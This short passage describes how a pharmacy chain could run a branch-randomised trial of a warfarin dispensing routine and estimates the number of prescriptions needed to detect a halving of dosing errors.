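A large pharmacy chain could test the whole routine by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its branches and counting errors in all of them. If the old estimate of 1.83 wrong warfarin doses per 1,000 prescriptions still holds, the chain would need about 26,000 warfarin prescriptions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% drop in the error rate. It would need more if errors cluster in particular branches.
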